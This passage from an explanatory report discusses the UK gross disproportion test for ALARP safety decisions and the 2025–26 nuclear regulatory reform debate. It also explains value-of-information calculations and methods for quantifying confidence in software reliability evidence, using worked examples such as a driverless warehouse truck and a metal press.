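This objection applies only to the part of the factor that allows for imprecision. The better reason for a bias towards safety is that the developer saves the money while somebody else gets hurt, which is as true of tests as of guards. Suppose a test has a one-in-ten chance of exposing a fault that would otherwise do £100,000 worth of harm. Ignoring the cost of repair, the test prevents £10,000 worth of harm on average. This is a crude version of what decision theorists call the value of information. If the developer gives harm to operators three times the weight of its own money, it should pay up to £30,000 for the test. It should apply that weight only once, to its best estimate of the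 harm. If it tripled the harm when valuing the fault and then tripled the result, it would count the weight twice and wrongly arrive at £90,000.

A factor that rises with risk is a poor way to allow for uncertainty, which HSE notes is generally greatest for events that are unlikely but severe. The old press with the long accident record would get a large factor, although its owner has measured the risk well, while a new press with barely tested software might get a small one. The factor is also hard to choose when evidence is missing, because it depends on how high the risk is, and the missing evidence may be needed to estimate that. A developer could avoid this problem by basing the factor on the worst plausible injury instead of the estimated risk.

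There is also a case for a high factor. Nobody knows what a test will find, so a developer can defend almost any estimate of its worth, and a high factor leaves some room for estimates that are too low. But a developer willing to understate the expected benefit can cancel a factor of ten by dividing the benefit by ten. Having someone independent make the estimate is better protection.

*Ways of Working* deals with evidence directly, in wording closer to the York group's than to Asquith's. The UK government and its partners agreed that the effort spent on determining whether a risk is ALARP should be "proportionate" to the risk and to the control measures. Industry had told them that it can be hard to decide when "enough evidence is enough". They responded that less evidence will do when the risk would be hard to distinguish from the risks people accept in everyday life. They also warned that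 cautious assumptions can accumulate across an assessment until it no longer reflects the actual risk of harm. The principles create no new legal requirements and do not specify how large the factor should be.

The starting point of the comparison can matter as much as the factor. HSE tells employers to compare each option with the present situation and choose the one that leaves the least risk, provided its cost is not grossly disproportionate. Suppose a code review costs £10,000 and prevents £8,000 of harm, while a review plus a mathematical proof costs £20,000 and prevents £9,000. Compared with doing nothing, the ratios of cost to harm prevented are 1.25 and about 2.2. With a factor of 3, both options pass, and HSE's rule, read literally, requires the more expensive one.

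But the proof adds only £1,000 of benefit for another £10,000. A developer who had already finished the review would find a cost-to-benefit ratio of 10 for the proof and be free to refuse it. It makes little sense for the required evidence to depend on whether the developer buys it in one package or two. Comparing each further piece of work with the evidence already in hand avoids this problem.

For the same reason, it makes sense to look at parts of a system separately. If the cost of applying a measure everywhere would be grossly disproportionate, HSE expects the employer to consider applying it where the risk is highest or the cost lowest. For example, it may be well worth proving that the few lines of press software that cut the power are correct, even if proving every function correct would cost far too much.

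### The dispute over "gross"

Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a measure is worthwhile if its benefits exceed its costs, which amounts to a factor of 1. This conflicts with a test that can require £10 of spending for £1 of benefit. With HSE's 2003 values and a factor of 10, a company might have to spend £13.4 million to prevent one expected death. An organisation using the same values and a factor of 1 would spend no more than £1.3 million. Moving money from the company to the organisation could prevent more deaths for the same total spending. The economist Michael Jones-Lee and the risk researcher Terje Aven examined the relationship between the two approaches in *ALARP—What does it really mean?* (2011).

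The objection is strongest when a single body pays for both kinds of measure, as a ministry might. A private company that avoids spending £13 million on a safety system will not necessarily spend the money on anyone else's safety.

Economists can also object that a disproportion factor hides the reasons for wanting more safety. HSE believes, for instance, that society minds one accident that kills ten people more than ten accidents that kill one each. An analyst could account for this by putting a higher value on preventing deaths in large accidents, which critics could see and dispute. If the analyst raises the disproportion factor instead, nobody can tell how much of it reflects aversion to large accidents and how much reflects doubt about the estimates, and doing both counts the aversion twice.

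The legal authority for the test is also less secure than HSE's guidance suggests. When the UK Supreme Court considered the test in *Baker v Quantum* in 2011, Lord Mance said that in his own view it was "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that requires an employer only to do what is reasonably practicable (quoted in Nail, 2025, *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*). The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce reports that people disagree about whether his comment is binding. It adds that in early cases courts asked only whether a precaution was disproportionate to the risk, and that the requirement of gross disproportion came later.

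In November 2025 the taskforce recommended replacing the test with a requirement that measures be proportionate. This would depend on the nature and likelihood of the hazard, the scale of the possible harm, the cost, time and difficulty of the measure, official guidance, and whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity. That last factor would bring in some of the wider benefits that the present test excludes. The taskforce described Britain as an outlier, since the International Commission on Radiological Protection refers only to proportionate decisions. Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, had proposed essentially the same test in its own submission, so its approval of the recommendation adds little independent support.

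The taskforce illustrates the effects of excessive caution with the British assessment of a Japanese-American reactor design, the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. Some inspectors objected to the position of its spent fuel pool, although it was standard for that type of reactor. One alternative needed a 230-metre ramp. The regulator eventually accepted the original design, after the dispute had used up significant time and money. The developer also added expensive air filters that reduced emissions by the equivalent of one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

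These cases show more about how people apply the test than about the test itself. The taskforce calls the alternatives to the fuel pool "grossly disproportionate", so the existing law already allowed the developer to refuse them. In another example, also under the existing law, the Atomic Weapons Establishment saved about £94 million and nine months by arguing for less stringent earthquake protection on a new facility. The taskforce found that companies often add controls, or do further work on the safety case, because they expect this to take less effort than arguing with the regulator. It also found that a large majority of ALARP assessments rest on qualitative arguments. If hardly anyone calculates a ratio, lowering the permitted ratio may change few decisions unless companies also become more willing to defend their decisions to the regulator.

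Supporters of the present test, gross disproportion, can argue that it guards against exaggerated costs. A company usually knows more than the regulator about its costs, and it has a reason to exaggerate them. In a close decision, a modest exaggeration could make a safety measure seem not worth its cost under a simple comparison, but it would usually make no difference under gross disproportion. *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration*, by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, notes that proportionality in nuclear regulation has traditionally operated within a highly precautionary framework, and calls for closer scrutiny of the proposed shift.

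### What the government has done since

The UK government accepted the principle of all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations within days, and published its plans in March 2026. It was more cautious than the taskforce about gross disproportion. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), it promises to define the term in secondary legislation, so that nuclear employers know what it means in practice, and to have regard to the taskforce's suggested changes. The document itself describes the test backwards, as if employers could refuse a measure whose benefit was grossly disproportionate to its cost.

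The government also promised that the change would not reduce the protection of workers or the public. It will struggle to keep that promise if it adopts the taskforce's test in full. If the factor for a high risk fell from 10 to 1, employers could refuse every measure that cost between one and ten times its benefit, and some of those measures prevent injuries. Protection would stay the same only if employers were already not taking such measures, or if they spent the savings on something that made people safer. A definition that kept a high factor for serious risks would avoid the conflict but give the taskforce much less of what it wanted.

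The UK government planned to consult industry and trade unions in the summer of 2026 and to finalise any changes before the end of the year. It gave a separate expert panel until June to clarify which nuclear risks are broadly acceptable, tolerable and intolerable. At the end of September, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that the Centre for British Progress had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Some of the risk definitions were more than 90 days late.

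The regulators have acted where no change in the law is needed. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) describes new guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) meant to make safety cases clearer and more proportionate. ONR is also revising the principles its inspectors use to assess them. According to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026), a public consultation on the revised principles closed on 18 September, and the final version is expected in December 2026. ONR's draft (2026) covers its risk framework, safety cases and programmable safety systems, so it is relevant to how much evidence nuclear operators will need for software.

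## Calculating what further evidence is worth

A disproportion factor multiplies the benefit of a measure, so somebody has to estimate that benefit first. The benefit of a test is hard to estimate because it depends on a result that nobody knows yet. Decision theorists deal with this by calculating the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. "Expected" means averaged over all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is.

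### Howard's clairvoyant

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, explained the method in *Information Value Theory* (1966), which appears in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). Claude Shannon's earlier theory of information, developed for communications, measures information by probability alone. If losing all your savings and eating whale for supper are equally unlikely, news of either carries the same amount of information under this measure. Howard wanted a measure that also reflected what the news was worth to someone making a decision.

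His example is a company bidding for a contract. The work could cost anything from nothing to $1 million, and the lowest rival bid could be anything from nothing to $2 million, with all amounts in each range equally likely. (Howard gave no currency, but his colleague James Matheson later used millions of dollars.) The company's best bid is $1.25 million, which gives an expected profit of about $281,000 after allowing for the chance of losing.

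Howard then imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal one of the unknown amounts. If the company knew its own cost, it could adjust its bid slightly and add about $10,000 to its expected profit. If it knew the lowest rival bid, it could bid just below it, or stay out if that bid was too low, and add about $281,000. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, but knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much because the company can do far more with it.

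No real investigation can do better than a clairvoyant, so these figures are upper limits. The company should not pay $20,000 for any study of its own costs, however good it is.

In 1968, Matheson applied the same reasoning to the analysis itself. A complete analysis of the company's costs would add $3,472 to the expected profit and cost $3,000, a net gain of $472. Three samples from a random simulation would add less, $2,270, but would cost only $1,450, giving a larger net gain of $820.

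### A truck in a dim warehouse

The same method works for safety evidence. In an invented example, a company has developed a driverless truck for warehouses. The truck detects people with a camera and a learned model, a program that has learned to recognise people from example pictures. The company claims in its safety case that the model also works in low light, but it has little evidence and thinks there is a 10% chance that the claim is false. If the claim is false, running the truck at full speed will cause an expected £2 million of harm. A speed limit in the dim aisles would prevent this harm, because the truck could stop in time even if it detected someone late. The limit would cost £300,000 in slower work.

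Without further evidence, the developer compares two expected losses:

- Full speed: 0.10 × £2,000,000 = £200,000
- Speed limit: £300,000

If the developer gives harm to workers no extra weight, it should run the truck at full speed.

Now suppose the developer could find out for certain whether the claim is true. If it is true, the truck can run at full speed and the loss is nothing. If it is false, the developer imposes the speed limit and loses £300,000. Before the developer knows which, the expected loss is

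0.90 × £0 + 0.10 × £300,000 = £30,000

Certainty would therefore reduce the expected loss from £200,000 to £30,000, so it is worth £170,000. The developer can turn down any test that costs more than this, however accurate it is.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose engineers can drive the truck past moving dummies in a darkened hall. If the claim is false, the truck has an 80% chance of failing this test. If the claim is true, it still has a 5% chance of failing. The overall chance of a failure is

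0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.08 + 0.045 = 0.125

After a failure, the chance that the claim is false is 0.08 ÷ 0.125, or 64%. Running at full speed would then have an expected loss of 0.64 × £2,000,000 = £1,280,000, so the developer should impose the speed limit.

The chance of a pass is 0.875. This includes a 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02 chance that the claim is false and the test has missed it. After a pass, the chance that the claim is false is therefore 0.02 ÷ 0.875, or about 2.3%. Full speed then has an expected loss of £45,714, much less than the cost of the speed limit, so the developer should run the truck at full speed. Before the test, the expected loss is

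0.125 × £300,000 + 0.875 × £45,714 = £37,500 + £40,000 = £77,500

Without the test it was £200,000, so the test is worth £122,500. The developer should buy it for £60,000 but not for £150,000.

There is an 87.5% chance that the truck will pass the test and the developer will do what it would have done anyway. Akinlotan, Warne and colleagues (2023) point out in *Beyond expected values* that an average hides how likely a test is to make no difference. In one example, conservationists are considering moving frogs to a site where there may be disease. Testing the site would increase the expected number of frogs by about ten, but there is a 40% chance that the test would not improve the outcome. A conservationist with little money or time might reasonably decide not to test. The truck developer has less reason to skip its test, because the result that would change its decision, though unlikely,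 could prevent injuries.

Information can also leave someone worse off than they would have been without it. The truck has a 4.5% chance of failing the test even though the claim is true, in which case the developer would pay £300,000 for a speed limit it did not need. Even perfect information about part of a problem can do this. Howard calculated in 1967 that the bidding company had a 7 in 32 chance of doing worse if it knew its own cost, for example because it would bid lower and win a contract that it would have won at the higher price. The value of information is positive on average, but a particular test may not pay for itself.

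### Perfect, partial and sample information

Decision theorists distinguish three measures of what evidence is worth, according to how much the decision-maker would learn. In the formulas below, L(a, s) is the loss if the developer takes action a and the truth is s. E is the expected value, and minₐ means the developer chooses the action with the smallest loss.

The expected value of perfect information is the expected loss from the best choice the developer can make now, minus the expected loss if it could learn the whole truth before choosing:

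minₐ E[L(a, s)] − E[minₐ L(a, s)]

For the truck, this is £200,000 − £30,000.

The expected value of partial perfect information applies when the truth has several parts and the developer could learn one of them, s₁, exactly:

minₐ E[L(a, s)] − E[minₐ E[L(a, s) | s₁]]

The upright bar means "given". The developer learns s₁, chooses the best action given that knowledge, and remains uncertain about everything else.

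The expected value of sample information applies to real tests, whose result x is only a clue to the truth:

minₐ E[L(a, s)] − E[minₐ E[L(a, s) | x]]

For the truck, this is £200,000 − £77,500.

In the first term of all three formulas, the developer has to make the same choice whatever the truth is, while in the second it can adapt its choice to what it has learned. If the same action is best whatever the developer learns, the two terms are equal and the information is worth nothing. The result is never negative, because a developer who learns something useless can ignore it.

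Suppose the £2 million of harm is an average. A false claim would lead to £1.2 million of harm if few people walk through the dim aisles and £2.8 million if many do, and the developer thinks these equally likely. Someone could find out which is true by counting people for a month. But the expected loss at full speed would be either £120,000 or £280,000, both below the £300,000 cost of the speed limit. The developer would choose full speed either way, so the count is worth nothing to this decision, even though it would move the estimate of the risk up or down by 40%.

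The sample measure can also help a developer decide how large a test should be. YHEC's *Expected value of sample information (EVSI)* (2016), a short guide from a health economics consultancy, recommends using it to choose a study's sample size. The truck developer could calculate the value of 100 test runs, then 200, then 300, and stop when the next hundred would cost more than the value they add. The value added by each further hundred eventually shrinks, because no number of runs can be worth more than the £170,000 that certainty would be worth.

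### Changing the figures

The value of a test depends on the test itself, the other options, and how the developer weighs harm. Each row of this table changes only one figure in the truck example.

| Change | Best choice without evidence | Value of perfect information | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full speed | £170,000 | £122,500 |
| Speed limit costs £50,000 | Speed limit | £45,000 | £3,750 |
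| Harm counts three times | Speed limit | £270,000 | £142,500 |
| Harm counts ten times | Speed limit | £270,000 | £0 |
| Claim has a 1% chance of being false | Full speed | £17,000 | £0 |

If the speed limit costs only £50,000, imposing it is better than running at full speed, which has an expected loss of £200,000. Certainty would let the developer avoid the limit in the 90% of cases where the claim is true, so it is worth 0.90 × £50,000 = £45,000. With the imperfect test, the expected loss is 0.125 × £50,000 + £40,000 = £46,250, which is only £3,750 less than the cost of the limit. A £60,000 test was worth buying when the limit was expensive, but now the developer should impose the limit without testing.

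A new option can also make information more valuable. In an example from Howard and Matheson's collection, Joe is considering buying a used car. There is an 80% chance that the car is good, in which case he would make $60, and a 20% chance that it is bad, in which case he would lose $100. A stranger who knows which it is offers to sell him the answer. The answer is worth $20 to Joe, because it has a 20% chance of saving him $100. The dealer then offers a guarantee, with which Joe would make $40 on a bad car but only $20 on a good one. Without the stranger's answer, Joe would still buy the car with no guarantee. But if he learned that the car was bad, he could now use the guarantee to turn a $100 loss into a $40 gain, so the answer is worth $28. Unlike the cheap speed limit, which is worth using without any further information, the guarantee is worth using only if Joe learns that the car is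 bad.

The developer therefore has to list all its options. If the truck developer overlooked the option of limiting the speed and thought its only alternative was to cancel the project at a cost of £3 million, it would run the truck at full speed even if it knew that the claim was false, so the test would seem to be worth nothing. The formulas also assume that people will take the best action after seeing the result. If a manager had already decided to ignore a failure, the test would be worth nothing, but that is a reason to overrule the manager rather than cancel the test.

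Counting harm three times, as a disproportion factor of 3 would, has a less obvious effect. Full speed now has a weighted expected loss of 0.10 × £6,000,000 = £600,000, so without evidence the developer should impose the £300,000 speed limit. With the test, it imposes the limit after a failure and runs at full speed after a pass, and the expected loss is

0.125 × £300,000 + 0.02 × £6,000,000 = £37,500 + £120,000 = £157,500

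The test is worth £300,000 − £157,500 = £142,500, only £20,000 more than before. Multiplying the original £122,500 by 3 would give £367,500, which is more than certainty would be worth and more than the speed limit costs. Multiplying worked for the metal press in the earlier example only because the developer would have put the press into service anyway and the calculation ignored repair costs.

Counting harm three times also changes why the test is useful. At the original weight, it helps because a failure leads the developer to add a speed limit, whereas at the higher weight it helps because a pass lets the developer leave the limit off. This saves money, but there is a 2% chance that the truck will pass, run at full speed and be unable to see people reliably in the dark. The workers would be safer if the developer skipped the test and imposed the limit.

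When harm counts ten times as much, the developer should impose the limit whatever the test result, because even after a pass, the remaining 2.3% chance that the claim is false has a weighted expected loss of about £457,000. Certainty would still be worth £270,000, so a much more accurate test could be worth buying.

The last row of the table is the most troubling because it shows how an overconfident developer can use this method to justify skipping a test that might have corrected its overconfidence. If the developer starts out 99% sure that the claim is true, a failed test raises the chance that it is false only to about 14%. The expected loss at full speed is then about £278,000, just under the cost of the limit, so on these figures the developer should ignore the failure and did not need to run the test. An assessor would probably want to know how the developer arrived at 99%.

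### Floods, nuclear waste and welds

Engineers have applied the method to real decisions, including whether to build a flood basin beside the Danube in Bavaria (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025, *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*). In an interim version of their model, the basin would cost €41.8 million and prevent an expected €48.5 million of flood damage, so building it was the better choice. The model had 14 uncertain inputs that further study could clarify, three of which are discussed in detail. The most important of the three was indirect damage, such as lost business, and knowing it exactly would be worth up to €215,000. Knowing the exact heights of the dikes would be worth about €200, and knowing how fast water flows out through a broken dike would be worth nothing.

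These figures depend heavily on how close the options are in expected value. Straub and colleagues discounted future costs and benefits at 2% a year. At 1%, the expected net benefit of the basin rose from €6.8 million to €27.7 million, and the value of learning about any of the inputs fell to almost zero. That value was highest at a discount rate of about 2.5%, where the basin only just broke even. In the truck example too, certainty about the low-light claim is worth most, £180,000, when the speed limit costs £200,000 and the two options are equally good.

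Straub and colleagues also compared three sites for a Swiss nuclear waste store on one criterion, the chance that erosion will expose the waste within a million years. This chance depends strongly on how fast the rock is rising, which geologists do not know precisely. But faster uplift makes exposure more likely at all three sites, and Nördlich Lägern remained the best site at every plausible rate. None of the uncertain inputs was worth studying further to choose a site.

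That result is reassuring only about the choice between the sites. The uplift rate could matter a great deal in deciding whether even the best site is safe enough to use. Safety cases are usually about this second kind of decision, so a developer who uses the method has to include the option of not going ahead.

Evidence about a rejected option can be worth more than evidence about the chosen one. Straub and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary protection systems, costing €13 million, €15 million and €17 million. On present knowledge, the €15 million system is the best choice. Knowing its exact strength would be worth €81,000, but knowing that of the cheapest system would be worth €459,000, because the cheapest system might turn out to be strong enough.

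They also warn against including in the calculation chance events that nobody can study in advance. In the same example, foreseeing everything, including the largest load on the system, would be worth about €2.3 million. Without foresight of that load, even a perfect model would be worth only €0.92 million. A developer who used the higher figure as a spending limit could approve research that cannot pay for itself.

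In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forrest and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a learned model that classifies X-ray images of welds. The model labels each weld as sound or as having cracks, pores or lack of penetration, where the weld metal does not go right through the joint. It classified 231 of 246 test images correctly. Di Francesco and colleagues compared having an inspector check every image at £350 each, relying on the model alone, and sending the inspector only the images in which the model detected a crack or lack of penetration. They assumed that the inspector never makes a mistake, which makes the comparison as hard as possible for the model.

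For sound welds, the mixed procedure was cheapest, at about £44 per image. For all three kinds of defect, the inspector was cheapest, because a defect the model misses can lead to an expensive failure. Further testing of the model would be worth nothing for sound welds, because no likely result would change the best procedure. For 100 images of welds with lack of penetration, further testing would be worth up to £5,107.

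The model had correctly classified all 60 test images showing lack of penetration. Further testing was still worth most for this defect because the three procedures had similar expected costs, so even a small change in the model's estimated reliability could change which was best. Di Francesco and colleagues conclude that developers should test where the results would most help the decision, which is not necessarily where they are least certain about the model.

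The £5,107 is of limited practical use because it applies to a batch in which every weld has the same defect. An inspector faces a mixture and does not know which welds are bad, so a company would have to repeat the calculation for the mixture it expects. Di Francesco and colleagues also treat a risk as ALARP once further testing would cost more than it is worth. That amounts to a disproportion factor of 1, whereas HSE, which three of the five authors list as an affiliation, requires gross disproportion.

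### Choosing tests for certification and defence

Aircraft makers and other manufacturers often destroy expensive parts in physical tests to show that a product is safe. *Smart design*, by the High Value Manufacturing Catapult (a British network of manufacturing research centres), describes an alternative called certification by analysis, in which computer models and simulation supply some of the evidence. The manufacturer then has to decide how many physical tests the simulations can replace.

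*The statistical foundations for risk-optimal certification by analysis* (2025), from the same organisation, describes how researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, approached this question. They estimated a mechanical property from physical test data and simulation results, while also estimating how imprecise, biased and unreliable the simulations were. They then compared the value of collecting more data with its cost to find the best mixture of testing and simulation. This mixture changed when they varied the quality of the simulations. Better evidence for the simulations strengthened the case for fewer physical tests.

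This account shows how the method could work for certification, but not how much a manufacturer would gain, because the organisation published no costs or savings with it. The organisation also cautions that each industry will have to consider its own risks, costs and regulations.

Unlike the truck developer, who had to decide whether to buy one test, weapons testers can decide after every shot whether to fire another. In *Experimental Design for Operational Utility*, Ferry (2023) developed a method for making these decisions, with support from the Pentagon's office for operational testing. His example is an imaginary system that either hits or misses. After each test, the testers can accept the system, reject it or continue, up to 100 tests.

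Ferry solves the problem backwards. After the hundredth test, the testers accept the system if its expected value is positive and reject it otherwise. One test earlier, they work out what they would do after a hit and after a miss, average the values of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and subtract the cost of the test. They continue only if the result is better than the value of stopping. Repeating this calculation back to the start gives the best decision for every possible number of hits and misses. After 5 hits and 20 misses, for example, the testers should reject the system immediately.

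The method takes account of what later tests could add, which is easy to overlook. One more test may seem worthless because it cannot change the decision by itself, even though a series of ten could. A developer who considered only the value of the next test might stop testing too early.

### Approval, trust and confidence for its own sake

A test that cannot change the decision is worth nothing in these calculations. Many developers would object that confidence is valuable anyway, because it wins regulatory approval and public trust. Wright (2026) notes that regulators in many sectors will not approve a product without physical test results. A manufacturer in such a sector may need the test even if it is already certain that its product is safe.

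Approval can enter the calculation as a change in the available options. Suppose a regulator lets the truck run at full speed in dim aisles only if it has passed the test in the darkened hall. Without the test, the developer can no longer choose full speed, with its expected loss of £200,000, and must impose the £300,000 speed limit. With the test, the expected loss is still £77,500. The test is now worth £300,000 − £77,500 = £222,500 to the developer, £100,000 more than before.

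That extra £100,000 exists only because of the regulator's rule. It gives the developer a good reason to buy the test, but it does not show that the rule is sensible. Ferry's example shows how a rule can encourage wasteful testing. In one version, the system is worth 20 units if the testers are 95% sure that it hits more than 80% of the time, and it loses 10 units otherwise. In the other versions, its value rises smoothly with its accuracy.

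When Ferry made each test ten times as expensive, the range of results after which testers should continue shrank considerably in the smooth versions but only modestly in the all-or-nothing version. In the all-or-nothing version, further testing could be worthwhile even when the system needed dozens of hits in a row to qualify, because the reward for just passing was so large. Yet the difference between just passing and just failing may hardly matter to the system's users.

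One of the smooth versions also puts a value on precise knowledge. Ferry assumes that people will use a system in more or fewer situations depending on how well they know its accuracy. Under this assumption, if tests are cheap, it can be worth continuing to test after 70 hits and 5 misses, even though the system is clearly good enough to accept. The extra tests are valuable because they help users decide when to rely on the system, not because confidence is valued for its own sake.

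Much of the apparent value of confidence comes from the later decisions it informs. If the truck developer plans to run the same truck in ten similar warehouses, where the possible harm and the cost of a speed limit are the same, one test can inform all ten decisions and is worth £1,225,000. Counting only the first warehouse would undervalue the test.

Public trust is harder to price, but the developer can include it if it can say how people would act differently. Suppose the warehouse workers are wary of the truck. If the truck passes a published test, they will be more willing to work near it, which will save the developer £20,000. If it fails, they will be more wary, even with a speed limit, which will cost the developer £20,000. Publishing the result is then worth 0.875 × £20,000 − 0.125 × £20,000 = £15,000, and the total value of the test rises from £122,500 to £137,500. The developer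 has to count the bad result as well as the good one. If it planned to publish only a pass, it would be paying for publicity, and workers who found out would have good reason not to trust its next report.

Some people may also value peace of mind even if it changes nothing they do. A developer could ask workers what it is worth to them and add that amount. But peace of mind is a poor guide to which tests to run, because workers could get plenty of it from a test that every truck passes. Such a test might also satisfy a careless regulator and reassure the public, and so be worth a great deal to the developer, but it would not show whether the truck can detect people in the dark. A developer who has to justify an assurance deficit should therefore list the value of approval and trust separately from the value of what the test could show about safety. Only the safety value bears on whether the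 gap in the evidence is worth closing for the people at risk.

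## Whether confidence can be put into numbers

To calculate what a test is worth, a developer needs to know the probability that a safety claim is false and how far each possible result should change that probability. In the driverless truck example, both figures were made up. Real developers get their best figures from repeated testing, where they can count passes and failures. Code reviews and training records give them nothing similar to count. Researchers have proposed ways to quantify that kind of evidence since the 1990s, but few of the engineers who would use them are enthusiastic.

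### Counting tests without a failure

Each time someone lifts the guard on the metal press, the software either cuts the power in time or fails to. If it fails with the same probability p every time, and no test influences the next, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ.

The developer wants to show that the failure rate is below some bound b. Software that fails at exactly the rate b would pass all n tests with probability (1 − b)ⁿ. If the developer runs enough tests to bring this down to 5%, any worse software has less than a 5% chance of passing them all. The number of tests needed is

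n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − b)

For a bound of 1 in 1,000, the formula gives −2.9957 ÷ −0.0010005, or about 2,994.2, so the developer needs 2,995 tests without a failure. A bound of 1 in 10,000 requires 29,956. For small bounds the formula is close to 3 ÷ b, so a bound ten times smaller requires about ten times as many tests. At one test a minute, the developer of the press would need about two days for 1 in 1,000, three weeks for 1 in 10,000 and nearly six years for 1 in a million.

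A developer who wants to allow for one failure needs about 4,740 tests to show the 1 in 1,000 bound. In practice the developer would probably repair the fault and then have to start the count again, because the repaired software is a different program. The tests also have to resemble real use, and the developer needs a way to detect every failure. Detecting failures is easy on the press, because an instrument can time how long the motor takes to stop.

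Statisticians call the result "95% confidence", meaning that bad software would seldom pass. A value-of-information calculation needs a different figure, the chance that this software is good, which also depends on how likely that seemed before testing. Suppose the software is either perfect or fails once in a thousand times, and the developer initially gives the bad version a 10% chance. After 2,995 passes, that chance falls to about 0.6%. If the developer had started at 90%, the same passes would leave it at about 31%.

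### Why testing cannot reach aircraft standards

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test systems such as flight controls. Safety requirements for such systems allowed a failure probability of between one in ten million and one in a billion for missions of one to ten hours. At one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, the software must average ten billion hours between failures. Testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years for one copy to fail, or 114 years for a failure among 10,000 copies running at once. These systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten copies.

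Some engineers hoped to shorten the wait by repairing faults as they appeared and extrapolating the improvement, a method called reliability growth modelling. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the one-in-a-billion standard, and the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear. Running several separately written programs and taking a majority vote does not solve the problem either. To calculate the benefit, engineers have to assume that the programs fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment could confirm this at such low failure rates.

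Testing takes less time for systems that rarely have to act. If software handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers would need about 16 months. This does not help with flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second, but it could help with a device that acts only in an emergency.

Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion the same year. They found that combining tests with other evidence, such as models of the system's structure and records of good engineering practice, would support stronger claims, though still not strong enough.

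Even a long perfect record justifies only a modest prediction. If an assessor starts out thinking that every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, then after n passes they should put the chance that the next m tests will all pass at (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1). After 2,995 passes, the chance of another 2,995 is about 50%, and the assessor can be 95% sure of only the next 157.

Standards have not resolved the difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 "highly" recommends probabilistic testing for its most critical class of software, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

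### Starting from a partial belief

Assessors usually know something about the software before testing begins, because they have seen the design and know who wrote it. To use this knowledge in an ordinary Bayesian calculation, they need a prior that specifies how likely they consider each possible failure rate, but hardly anyone can honestly supply that much detail.

In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes how an analyst takes every prior consistent with those beliefs, updates each with the test results, and reports the worst answer. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that no prior consistent with the stated beliefs can give lower confidence than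 this answer.

For example, the developer of the press might be able to defend a single statement, that there is a 90% chance that the software fails no more than once in 10,000 times. The claim to be shown is weaker, that it fails no more than once in 1,000 times. The most pessimistic prior puts the whole 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000. It puts the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where the claim is false but tests are least likely to reveal it. After n passes, the probability that the claim is true is at least

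0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ ÷ (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

The probability that the claim is true reaches 95% after 830 tests. A developer who could defend only a 50% chance would need 3,270 tests. Unlike the classical 95%, this figure is a probability that the claim is true, so the developer can use it to calculate what more testing is worth.

The saving in tests depends entirely on the 90% figure, which did not come from these tests. But reviewers can challenge one stated belief much more easily than a complete prior, and they can see at once how many tests it replaces.

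*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if the tests may be related and the prior evidence is weak, a conservative assessor can become less confident as passes accumulate. For example, software that fails independently once in 10,000 runs has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of completing 100,000 runs without a failure. If the runs are so alike that they all pass or all fail together, software that just misses the 1 in 1,000 bound has a 99.9% chance of completing them. A very long perfect record therefore fits the less reliable software with related tests better than the more reliable software with independent ones. At that point, the developer would gain more by showing that the tests differ from one another than by running more of them.

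### Numbers for reviews, analyses and records

When evidence can't be counted, assessors have to supply the probabilities themselves. Many methods use a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain statements with arrows showing which affect which. The assessor fills in a table of probabilities for each statement, and a program calculates how learning about one statement should change belief in the others.

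Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give an example about software testing. Their network covers whether the specification, the software and the test oracle (which judges each test result) are right, and whether the software passes its tests. They assume that wrong software passes 5% of the time with a correct oracle and 30% of the time with a bad one. From these and other inputs, they report that wrong software would pass 33% of the time, or 13% if testers first make sure that the specification is easy to test against.

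The 33% must be a mistake, because a weighted average of 5% and 30% cannot exceed 30%. Recalculating from Bloomfield and Rushby's printed tables gives about a 14% chance of a false pass, which falls to about 8% when the specification is checked, so their practical advice still holds. They also say that they "plucked from the air" all the inputs, and that the relationships between the numbers matter more than their values. Even so, it is easy to miss a simple error when a program produces the answer.

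Dempster-Shafer theory lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) reproduces an example in which an assessor rates some test results as 50% sufficient, 20% insufficient and 30% undecided. The assessor rates a fault tree analysis, which traces the combinations of failures that could cause an accident, as 70% sufficient, 10% insufficient and 20% undecided.

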